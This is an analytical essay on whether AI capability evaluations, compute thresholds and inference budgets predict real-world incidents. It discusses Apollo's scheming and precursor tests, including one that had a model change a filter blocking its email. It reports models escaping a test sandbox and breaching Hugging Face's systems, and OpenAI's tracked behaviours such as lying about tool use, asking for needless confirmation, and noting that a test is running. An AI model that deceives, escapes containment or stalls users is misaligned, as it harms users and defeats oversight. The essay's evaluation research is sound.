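# Whether AI capability evaluations at different compute scales have predicted real-world incidents

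## What it would mean for an evaluation to predict an incident

AI capability evaluations test what an AI model can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw out its abilities. Developers and government institutes run them before a model's release, mostly on tasks that could cause harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen. Lawmakers and companies often decide whether a model needs these tests based on the amount of computation used to train it. This practice rests on the predictions that more computation makes a model more capable and that a model with high scores on dangerous tasks is more likely to be involved in real harm later.

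Nobody seems to have tested that whole forecast. A search of the literature in autumn 2026 found no published study that links training compute, pre-release evaluation results and later incidents across a set of models, though one may exist. The closest study found is from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, counted the misbehaviour in those replies, and compared the count with misbehaviour in conversations after release. They counted misbehaviour whether or not it harmed anyone, and did not include training compute.

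*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) also comes close to testing whether evaluations predict incidents. It matched 1,901 recorded AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had described to the US securities regulator before and after each one. Half the incidents were of a type that the company never disclosed. The study tests whether companies' disclosures to investors anticipated real incidents, but it has no evaluation scores or compute figures.

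### The terms, with a learner driver

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is like the hours of lessons a learner driver takes. Effective compute adjusts that number for better methods. A model built with better algorithms may match one trained with twice the operations, just as ten hours with a good instructor may be worth twenty with a poor one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that some company safety policies use "effective compute" more loosely, for anything that makes models more capable. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses on a task, often under a limit on time, attempts or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), much as a driving examiner limits the time and number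 of tries for parking the car.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, much as a driving test measures whether someone can drive. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way in ordinary use. A driver who passes the test may still speed whenever the road is empty. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) estimated capability and propensity for six families of language models, and predicted the models' behaviour better using both than using either alone.

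A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use or behaviour, such as a speed limiter in a car or a refusal or filter in a model. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, measured in miles for a driver and in conversations, users or agent runs for a model. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that without this rate, it is hard to tell a more harmful system from one that more people use.

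Definitions of an incident differ. Allmendinger and colleagues define it as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include events that could have caused harm. A town with ten crashes and a hundred near misses would have ten incidents under the narrow definition and 110 under the broad one. Public databases of AI incidents differ in much the same way.

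### Two meanings of "compute scale"

A claim that danger rises with compute may be about how much computation went into training a model, or about how much the model may spend during the test. Only the first is a fixed property of the model. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) gives the formula that shows how much the second can matter. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on a single attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

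$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at 5%, twenty attempts bring the chance to 64%, and the model is exactly what it was before.

Barnett and Thiergart describe an early case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Most of the improvement came from better elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance, and the rest came from extra attempts, with no change in training compute. An evaluation with a small test budget may therefore predict rather little about what an attacker with a large budget could do.

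### From compute to a recorded incident

Between a training run and an entry in an incident database lie several steps, and each can fail to follow from the one before:

compute → evaluation score → behaviour after release → harm → recorded incident

A large training run may produce a model with a mediocre score. A model with a high score may behave well in use, or misbehave in ways that hurt nobody. And a model may harm people without any journalist, court or database editor hearing of it.

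The correlation between the first stage and the last can be much weaker than the correlations along the individual links. If each stage depends only on the one before it and all the relations are linear, the overall correlation is the product of the correlations along the four links. Four links at 0.8 give about 0.41, and if any one of them drops to 0.2, the product falls to about 0.10. Real links will not fit these assumptions exactly, since some of them surely have thresholds and feedback. Still, the calculation shows why a strong finding about one link, such as that training compute predicts test scores, settles little about the whole chain.

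### Four things that "predict" can mean

Test designers use the term predictive validity for the degree to which a result forecasts a later outcome, where someone measures that outcome independently of the test. A driving test has it if people who pass with few faults go on to have fewer crashes. Validity attaches to a particular use of a score, as *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) stresses, and the same score can serve one use and fail another. People who argue that evaluations do or do not predict incidents tend to run together at least four claims:

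- The order of models by test score matches their order by later harm.
- The forecast rate of harm is close to the rate that then occurs. This match is calibration: over many days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 70% of them.
- The result arrives early enough for someone to act on it.
- The test concerns the kind of harm that then happens.

A hypothetical example shows how the first two can differ. Evaluators test three models for cyberattack skill and turn each score into a forecast of serious incidents per million sessions of use. A year later, they have the actual incident rates.

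| Model | Test score | Forecast rate (per million sessions) | Actual rate (per million sessions) | Sessions (millions) | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 40% | 2 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| C | 60% | 3 | 30 | 5 | 150 |

The forecast ranks the models correctly by incident rate, but its rates are too low by a factor of ten. An agency that hired enough staff for the implied 155 incidents would have faced 1,550. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the test had the order backwards, because the weakest model had by far the most use. A forecast of 20 per million for every model would have the opposite problem, matching the average of the three actual rates without showing which model to worry about.

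Williams and colleagues compared 60 pairs of forecast and actual misbehaviour rates in OpenAI's data and found a very good correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Yet for one behaviour, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. The forecasts were useful for telling common problems from rare ones, but a developer who had set a limit of, say, 5 per 100,000 on that behaviour would have wrongly expected the model to stay under it.

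A ranking of only a handful of models can look impressive by luck. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which compares AI agents' scores on several safety benchmarks, a correlation of −0.64 across seven models became +0.02 across eighteen. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The claim about early warning has had the least encouraging results so far. Developers' safety policies often rely on precursor capabilities, weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones and leave time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the dangerous skill may follow its precursor before the next test, or that a single improvement may produce both at once. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried using precursor tests to predict scheming, in which a model covertly works towards goals that its users did not give it. Its report,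 *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, concludes that the tests were clearly not reliable enough for the role such tests have in safety policies. Apollo was only predicting the results of other tests, which should have been easier than predicting real-world incidents.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the kinds of risk that developers mention in nearly 460,000 model cards (the descriptions that accompany published models) with real incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, and researchers about wider social effects. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the incidents. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and found that harm was more often associated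 with misuse, weak governance or an unsuitable setting than with a defect in the model. They treat that finding as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately on which failure was to blame. They also observe that harm can build up over months of conversation with a chatbot even if no single reply would fail a test that judges replies one at a time. This point hardly depends on the coding.

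An evaluation score should also predict incidents better than basic facts about the model do, such as its training compute. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes a similar standard for people who forecast a model's test results, grading them against a control group that knows little more than the model's training compute and size. If training compute alone ranked models correctly by later harm, an evaluation could not improve the ranking, though it might still identify the kind of harm or better estimate its rate.

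### "Could, if someone tried and nothing stopped it"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". On this account, a high score on a test of cyberattack skill supports a conditional claim about what would happen if someone gave the model the task and nothing stood in the way. For an incident to occur, a person with a motive and access has to actually make the attempt, the safeguards have to fail, and the attack has to work on a real target.

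The absence of incidents is weak evidence about a model's capability. Suppose people make ten serious attempts at some attack with a model in a year. Its safeguards stop nine in ten, so one gets through on average, and the model succeeds at half of those that do. The expected number of incidents is 0.5, and if incidents are rare and independent, the chance of a year with none is 61%. For a model that succeeds at only a tenth of the attempts that get through, the chance is 90%. A year without incidents is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with the weaker model as with the much stronger one.

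Safeguards also make it harder to check whether a test predicted an incident, because companies often add them in response to a worrying result. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that a model with dangerous capabilities may still be safe to offer through a controlled interface if its safeguards make it consistently refuse dangerous requests. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, that alone doesn't show whether the tests were a false alarm, the safeguards worked, or no one tried.

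A clean test result has similar limits. Zero successes in 128 attempts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3/128, or 2.3%, by the rule that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies to reasoning problems. If thousands of people try, a rate that high would produce many successes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations; a simulation of 1 million would have roughly a 10% chance of containing it. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

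A single incident does not confirm the forecast, because someone who breaks into a company's network with a chatbot's help might have managed without it. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Some damage also comes from too little capability. In the tests reported in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the smallest model did damage on 7 of 20 tasks, while each of the four most capable did damage on only one. The models differed in more than capability, so this is only a correlation. An incident caused by too little capability would count against the assumption that higher scores mean more harm.

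Some incidents settle whether a model can do something. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the event from OpenAI's preliminary account, in which the models exploited a previously unknown flaw. The incident shows that those models could do this under those conditions. One event cannot show how often they would do it, or whether models with lower scores would do it less often. Evidence against a claim of capability would be a record of failed attempts by competent people with the safeguards off.

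## From compute to evaluation results

### How compute came to decide which models get tested

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or company policy requires tests, reports or other duties. The EU's AI Act sets one at $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the unit in *Training Compute Thresholds* with an NVIDIA A100, a chip that many developers have used for training. At its rated speed, one A100 performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week. Reaching $10^{25}$ in a week would take about 53,000 of them, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

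The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give a formula for estimating training compute from the model itself. For a large language model of the "dense" type, in which every parameter (a number that training adjusts) takes part in every calculation, it is roughly

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, just over the threshold.

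A model that crosses the EU's compute threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The company then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. It may argue that its model is an exception, using forecast or actual benchmark scores as evidence, but not its safeguards. The Commission can also use test results to place a model below the threshold in the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

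There is little record yet of how this works in practice. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some of the requests concerned independent external evaluations.

The US figure is ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier AI law, passed that year, uses the same threshold.

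Two companies had meanwhile tied their tests to growth in effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, three months later, called for them at every doubling. A developer scaling up tenfold would run three rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule (at 2, 4 and 8 times the starting compute) and one under Anthropic's (at 4 times). Both companies have since rewritten these policies. OpenAI's 2025 version applies according to the type of release and covers every frontier model the company plans to offer to the public. Anthropic's 2026 version is built around published risk reports.

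### An imperfect filter, or the wrong measure

Heim and Koessler, who make the most careful case for compute thresholds, call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risk. They would use it only to pick out models for closer examination, and would choose safeguards based on evaluations of those models.

Advocates of compute thresholds start with compute for mostly practical reasons. A company can estimate compute before it trains a model, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users. An outside party, such as the firm that rents out the chips, can check the estimate. Cheating is hard because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Training costs also rise with compute, so a threshold spares small companies. Advocates think risk estimates, capability tests and effective compute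 would all track danger better, but that none is as easy to measure early on.

The empirical argument linking compute to capability has two steps. Studies of "scaling laws" find that more training compute lowers a model's loss, which for a language model is its error in predicting text. Lower loss then tends to go with better performance on useful and dangerous tasks, though this second step is much less firmly established than the first.

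In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) disputes the second step. She argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can know whether a threshold is set at the right level. She adds that no policy includes an explanation for choosing $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ over a larger or smaller figure. When she wrote in July 2024, no model in public use met the US threshold, but she points to harms such as toxic text in models far below both thresholds.

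Hooker also shows that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion, and the 8-billion version of Llama-3 outperforms the 180-billion Falcon. She credits better data and training methods. But a model with a twentieth of the parameters uses just as much training compute if it processes twenty times as many tokens, so comparisons by model size can overstate how poorly compute predicts performance.

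These examples weaken Heim and Koessler's position less than they first seem to. A compute threshold can work as a filter even if compute is a poor guide to how capable the models below it are, as long as the most dangerous models are above it. A small model that beats a large model from two years earlier may still be far from the frontier. The filter would fail if a model with dangerous capabilities stayed under the threshold, and Hooker's leaderboard comparisons don't establish that any did.

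Her objection to fixed numbers is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler themselves report that the compute used in large training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer at $10^{25}$ FLOP reaches $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ in two years, and a threshold that once covered a handful of models soon covers many. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission can do so, but the threshold was still $10^{25}$ FLOP as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

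Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine several measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to revise thresholds and add other measures, such as the number of users. The two sides agree more about what to do than the tone of their exchange suggests. Neither claims that training compute alone is enough to predict how much harm a particular model will do.

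### What loosens the link

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a run of $C$ operations after $t$ years of progress is worth

$$C_{\text{effective}} = C \times g^{t}$$

in terms of the older methods. Take a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP that benefits from two years of progress. At a threefold improvement a year, its effective compute is $9 \times 10^{25}$. At sixfold, it is $3.6 \times 10^{26}$. A policy that required tests at $10^{26}$ of effective compute would exempt the model on one estimate and catch it on the other, and the tipping point is a yearly improvement of only about 3.2. Nobody knows the true rate well enough to settle a case this close. Heim and Koessler's preference for counting plain operations makes more sense in light of that.

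Counting plain operations has the opposite weakness, because the threshold stays fixed while methods improve. At the threefold rate, a capability that once took $10^{26}$ FLOP would take $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two years, just above the EU threshold. At the sixfold rate, it would take $2.8 \times 10^{24}$, well below the threshold.

Post-training can have a similar effect. This is the work developers do on a model after the main training run, such as teaching it to follow instructions or reason step by step. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At those rates, a $10^{25}$ model would perform like one trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$.

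Even so, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the count, mainly because scaling laws describe only the main run and because post-training used little compute. It usually took around 1% as much as the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, companies should count nearly all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data, even data they later discard.

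Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 did better on most tests, so ranking the two models' capabilities by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, which would make this an exception. The exception still matters because both were flagship models from one of the largest developers.

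A model can also change substantially while keeping the same name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the later version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. A single compute figure for "Mythos Preview" would not distinguish between the two versions.

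Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, passing on some of the parent's ability with relatively little compute. Under the EU guidelines, companies should leave the parent's own training out of the student's compute total. Suppose a parent took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and a student takes $4 \times 10^{24}$, including the compute used to generate the parent's outputs. The student falls below the EU threshold even though it depends on a training run five times that threshold. The Commission could still designate the student as high-impact, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was, probably by testing it.

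All of this assumes that compute figures are available, but for many leading models they are not. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute from its 2023 technical report, and Epoch had to estimate the figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The EU's rules produce better figures, since companies must report compute to two significant figures and aim to be within 30% of the true value. But those reports go to the Commission, so outside researchers have to work with estimates. If the estimates for two models are $2 \times 10^{25}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$, each uncertain by a factor of three, researchers can't be sure which model used more compute, whereas they could if both figures were within 30% of the true value.

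### Compute spent during the test

Hooker lists inference compute among the things that training compute leaves out, and AISI has since measured how much it matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger token budgets than usual. When a model's context window filled up, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary so that the model could continue. Models could also submit new answers after a wrong one. For each budget $t$, the researchers recorded the share of attempts that succeeded within $t$ tokens, which produced a curve instead of a single score.

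On five of the benchmarks, they compared the budget that published tests typically allow with a larger one:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
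| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the typical budgets were already large, so they less than doubled. HealthBench scores barely moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath average is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the results varied widely between models.

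Gains were also larger when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. All the cyber tests included it. That seems reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can often see whether a break-in has worked, but a patient who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis usually has no comparable check.

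Cyber skills are among those most sensitive to the budget. AISI's main cyber benchmark has 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. McFadyen and colleagues ran ten models on it with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and measured how steeply each curve was rising at the end:

$$g = \frac{S(50\text{M}) - S(25\text{M})}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

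A curve counted as levelling off if $g$ was below 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. None of the ten had levelled off, but a curve needs little improvement to count as rising. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, two extra successes during the second half of the budget are enough.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security firm Irregular, provides better evidence of a real effect. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks in the study only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The study covered only some of AISI's private tasks, and AISI says the samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

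The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI tracks the "80% time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

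The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert only 12 hours, and just six tasks take eight hours or more. The direction of the effect is more certain, and AISI has a plausible explanation. In its cyber tasks and in software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the tokens needed for success rose roughly in proportion to the time a human would need. An agent might use thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on a one-hour task. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

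AISI knows that its small budget of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do, but has kept it the same for every model since 2024 so that their results are comparable. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. A budget that works well for tracking progress can therefore be a poor choice for judging danger.

### Why a score needs its budget

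People who misuse a model choose their own budgets. To forecast how often they will succeed, an evaluator needs to know how many attempts they make at each budget as well as the model's success rate there:

$$\text{expected successes} = \sum_b n_b \, S(b),$$

where $n_b$ is the number of attempts with budget $b$.

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts with 2.5 million tokens and in 40% with 50 million. If 1,000 attackers each make one attempt with 2.5 million tokens, about 100 succeed. If 200 of them use 50 million tokens instead, about 160 succeed, although the model and the number of attempts are the same. An evaluator who knows only the 10% figure can't distinguish these two cases, and someone who later compares that figure with a count of real attacks can't either.

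Almost anyone can also afford the larger budget. In AISI's study with Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense falls mainly on evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks several times. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model, while an attacker may need only one success against one target. As token prices fall, attackers can also afford more attempts with the same model, so a test result from launch day becomes less informative about what they can do with it.

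Comparisons between models also become less reliable. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so two models that look similar at 2.5 million tokens may be far apart at 50 million. They recommend that evaluators publish the whole curve, since its upper end shows what a well-funded attacker could do and its lower end shows what someone with little money could do. This would make it easier to compare test results with later incidents than the single scores that developers mostly report now, though it would still leave $n_b$ unknown.

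### A back-test of early-warning tests

Whatever the budget, evaluators also have to choose what to test, and they rarely check afterward whether that choice worked. Apollo Research did check, in its attempt to predict scheming from precursor tests.

By May 2024, Apollo had built two sets of precursor tests. One measured whether a model could reason about its own situation. In a typical task, the model had to send an email containing a word that a filter was blocking, which meant noticing the filter and changing it. The other measured whether a model could keep track of what another person knew, for instance by ordering supplies for a party without spoiling the surprise. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, which gave a model a goal that conflicted with the wishes of its developers or users and recorded whether it used deception. Every test had easy, medium and hard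 versions, with more hints in the easier ones. Apollo later ran all the tests on 22 models, 100 times per test.

Apollo first compared the results with a general index of model capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the variation associated with general capability, about two thirds for the precursor tests and one sixth for the scheming tests. The scheming correlation was not statistically significant, but it fell just short of the roughly 0.42 needed with 22 models, so it is not evidence of no relationship.

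The precursor tests were poor at predicting the scheming tests. Apollo looked for a warning threshold, a precursor score below which no model would exceed some limit on scheming. It tried 100 pairs of cut-offs at each difficulty level, but the pairs that missed few models were often trivial because the scheming limit was so high that hardly any model could exceed it. The easy precursor tests had some predictive value, but Apollo describes the hard ones as neutral or actively misleading. It attributes this to their design, since many of the hard tasks depended on one unusual insight, such as realising that something was altering the model's own output. Even very capable models often missed that insight and scored zero.

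Apollo published this as a research note and says the analysis is less rigorous than a paper would require. It used few tests, and another set might do better. The scheming tests also mixed what models can do with what they tend to do, which probably made the scores harder to predict from capability alone. On the other hand, Apollo fitted its predictions to results it already had. An evaluator in 2024 would have had to choose the cut-offs without seeing any scheming scores, and would presumably have done worse.

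If a precursor test mostly tracks general capability, as the 0.816 figure may indicate, a developer who already has a general capability score learns less from the test than its name suggests. Apollo advises testing for the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

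## From evaluation results to behaviour after release

The second *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Test questions are often unlike what users ask, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues gives figures on both problems.

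### Replaying real conversations

The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A grader (another OpenAI model with written instructions) marks each reply that shows a tracked behaviour. The share of marked replies becomes the forecast, and the researchers freeze both the forecast and the instructions.
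5. After the release, the same grader marks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to find a hotel with a pool. The new model answers the same request. If it claims to have checked a booking site without doing so, the grader marks the reply as lying about tools. If the grader marks 198 of 100,000 replies this way, the forecast is 198 per 100,000 turns.

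Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast how each of the last three models would behave from conversations with its predecessor. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were types of deception, such as presenting invented facts as true.

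Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, and even those have a slightly awkward history. The researchers registered a first set publicly on 6 March 2026. After the release they improved the simulation, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The main results therefore use forecasts that are blind to the outcomes but partly later than the release. (The paper places the first registration before the release as well, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, is dated 5 March. A day's difference hardly matters, since the measurement period only began on 12 March.)

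### Predicting which way a behaviour will move

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which covers nine of the disallowed-content behaviours and uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where the real rate of one of these behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7, which is close to chance.

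Difficult prompts can mislead because a model can get worse on the hardest requests while getting better on the ones people usually make. For help with violent crime, the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1, but the rate of unsafe answers in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns. The simulation also showed a fall.

The simulation's lead of 12 to 7 on the 13 large changes is less solid than it looks. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concern extremist content. No model gave an extremist answer to those prompts, so the test scores were tied at zero while the real rate changed, and a tie counts as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation leads by 9 to 7 out of ten. On the 14 smaller changes, the difficult prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the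 blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation was right on all four of these and the difficult prompts on two.

Still, this is decent evidence that, as one would expect, a random sample of ordinary conversations is a better guide to ordinary use than a collection of hard cases.

### Why old rates forecast almost as well

A much simpler forecast is that GPT-5.4 will have the same rates measured for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this forecast, but it did not.

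They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a forecast gives a behaviour probability $p$ per turn, and the behaviour then turns up in $K$ of $N$ turns, the loss is

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right].$$

The simulation had the lower (better) loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of the old rates. To test the difference, the researchers averaged the 20 differences in loss under every possible combination of plus and minus signs, about a million in all. Some 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did ($p = 0.6567$). The first registered forecasts gave nearly the same result ($p = 0.64$). The April version looked better ($p = 0.20$), partly because of a copying error in one of the old rates. The researchers later corrected the error, which made the simulation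 look worse.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% success rates for predicting direction but omitted this comparison. A reader would reasonably think the forecasts had beaten every alternative.

Eight of the 20 behaviours show what happened, in cases per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
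|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Mentioning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

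The first four predictions were successful. A forecast that assumed no change in the rate of lying about tools would have missed a threefold rise. For the last four, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose.

The loss gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few of them largely determine the average. The simulation did much worse than the other method on invented facts, and better by almost as much on lying about tools. Without the calculator behaviour, the two methods would score nearly the same. The result therefore provides no evidence that the simulation is better overall, but a test with 20 behaviours and one release could easily miss a modest advantage.

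A correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates can occur even if the forecasts are poor at predicting changes. Someone who predicts next January's temperature in twenty cities by copying last January's will also get a very high correlation, because Cairo is always warmer than Oslo, but will have no idea whether next January will be unusually cold. Misbehaviour rates also differ widely from one another and often change little between models. For GPT-5.4 they ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, a factor of almost 150, and about half of them had changed by a factor of 1.5 or less since GPT-5.2.

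If the changes are unrelated to the old rates, copying the old rates gives a correlation of about

$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(s_d/s_x)^2}},$$

where $s_x$ is the spread of the old rates across behaviours and $s_d$ is the spread of the changes, both on a logarithmic scale. In the GPT-5.4 data, $s_x$ is about 0.65 and $s_d$ about 0.33, which gives 0.89. The correlation calculated directly from the published rates is 0.87 for the old rates and 0.88 for the simulation. The typical error is about the same too, with a median factor of roughly 1.5 for both. The figure of 0.91 comes from all three releases together, and it includes the same 20 behaviours three times.

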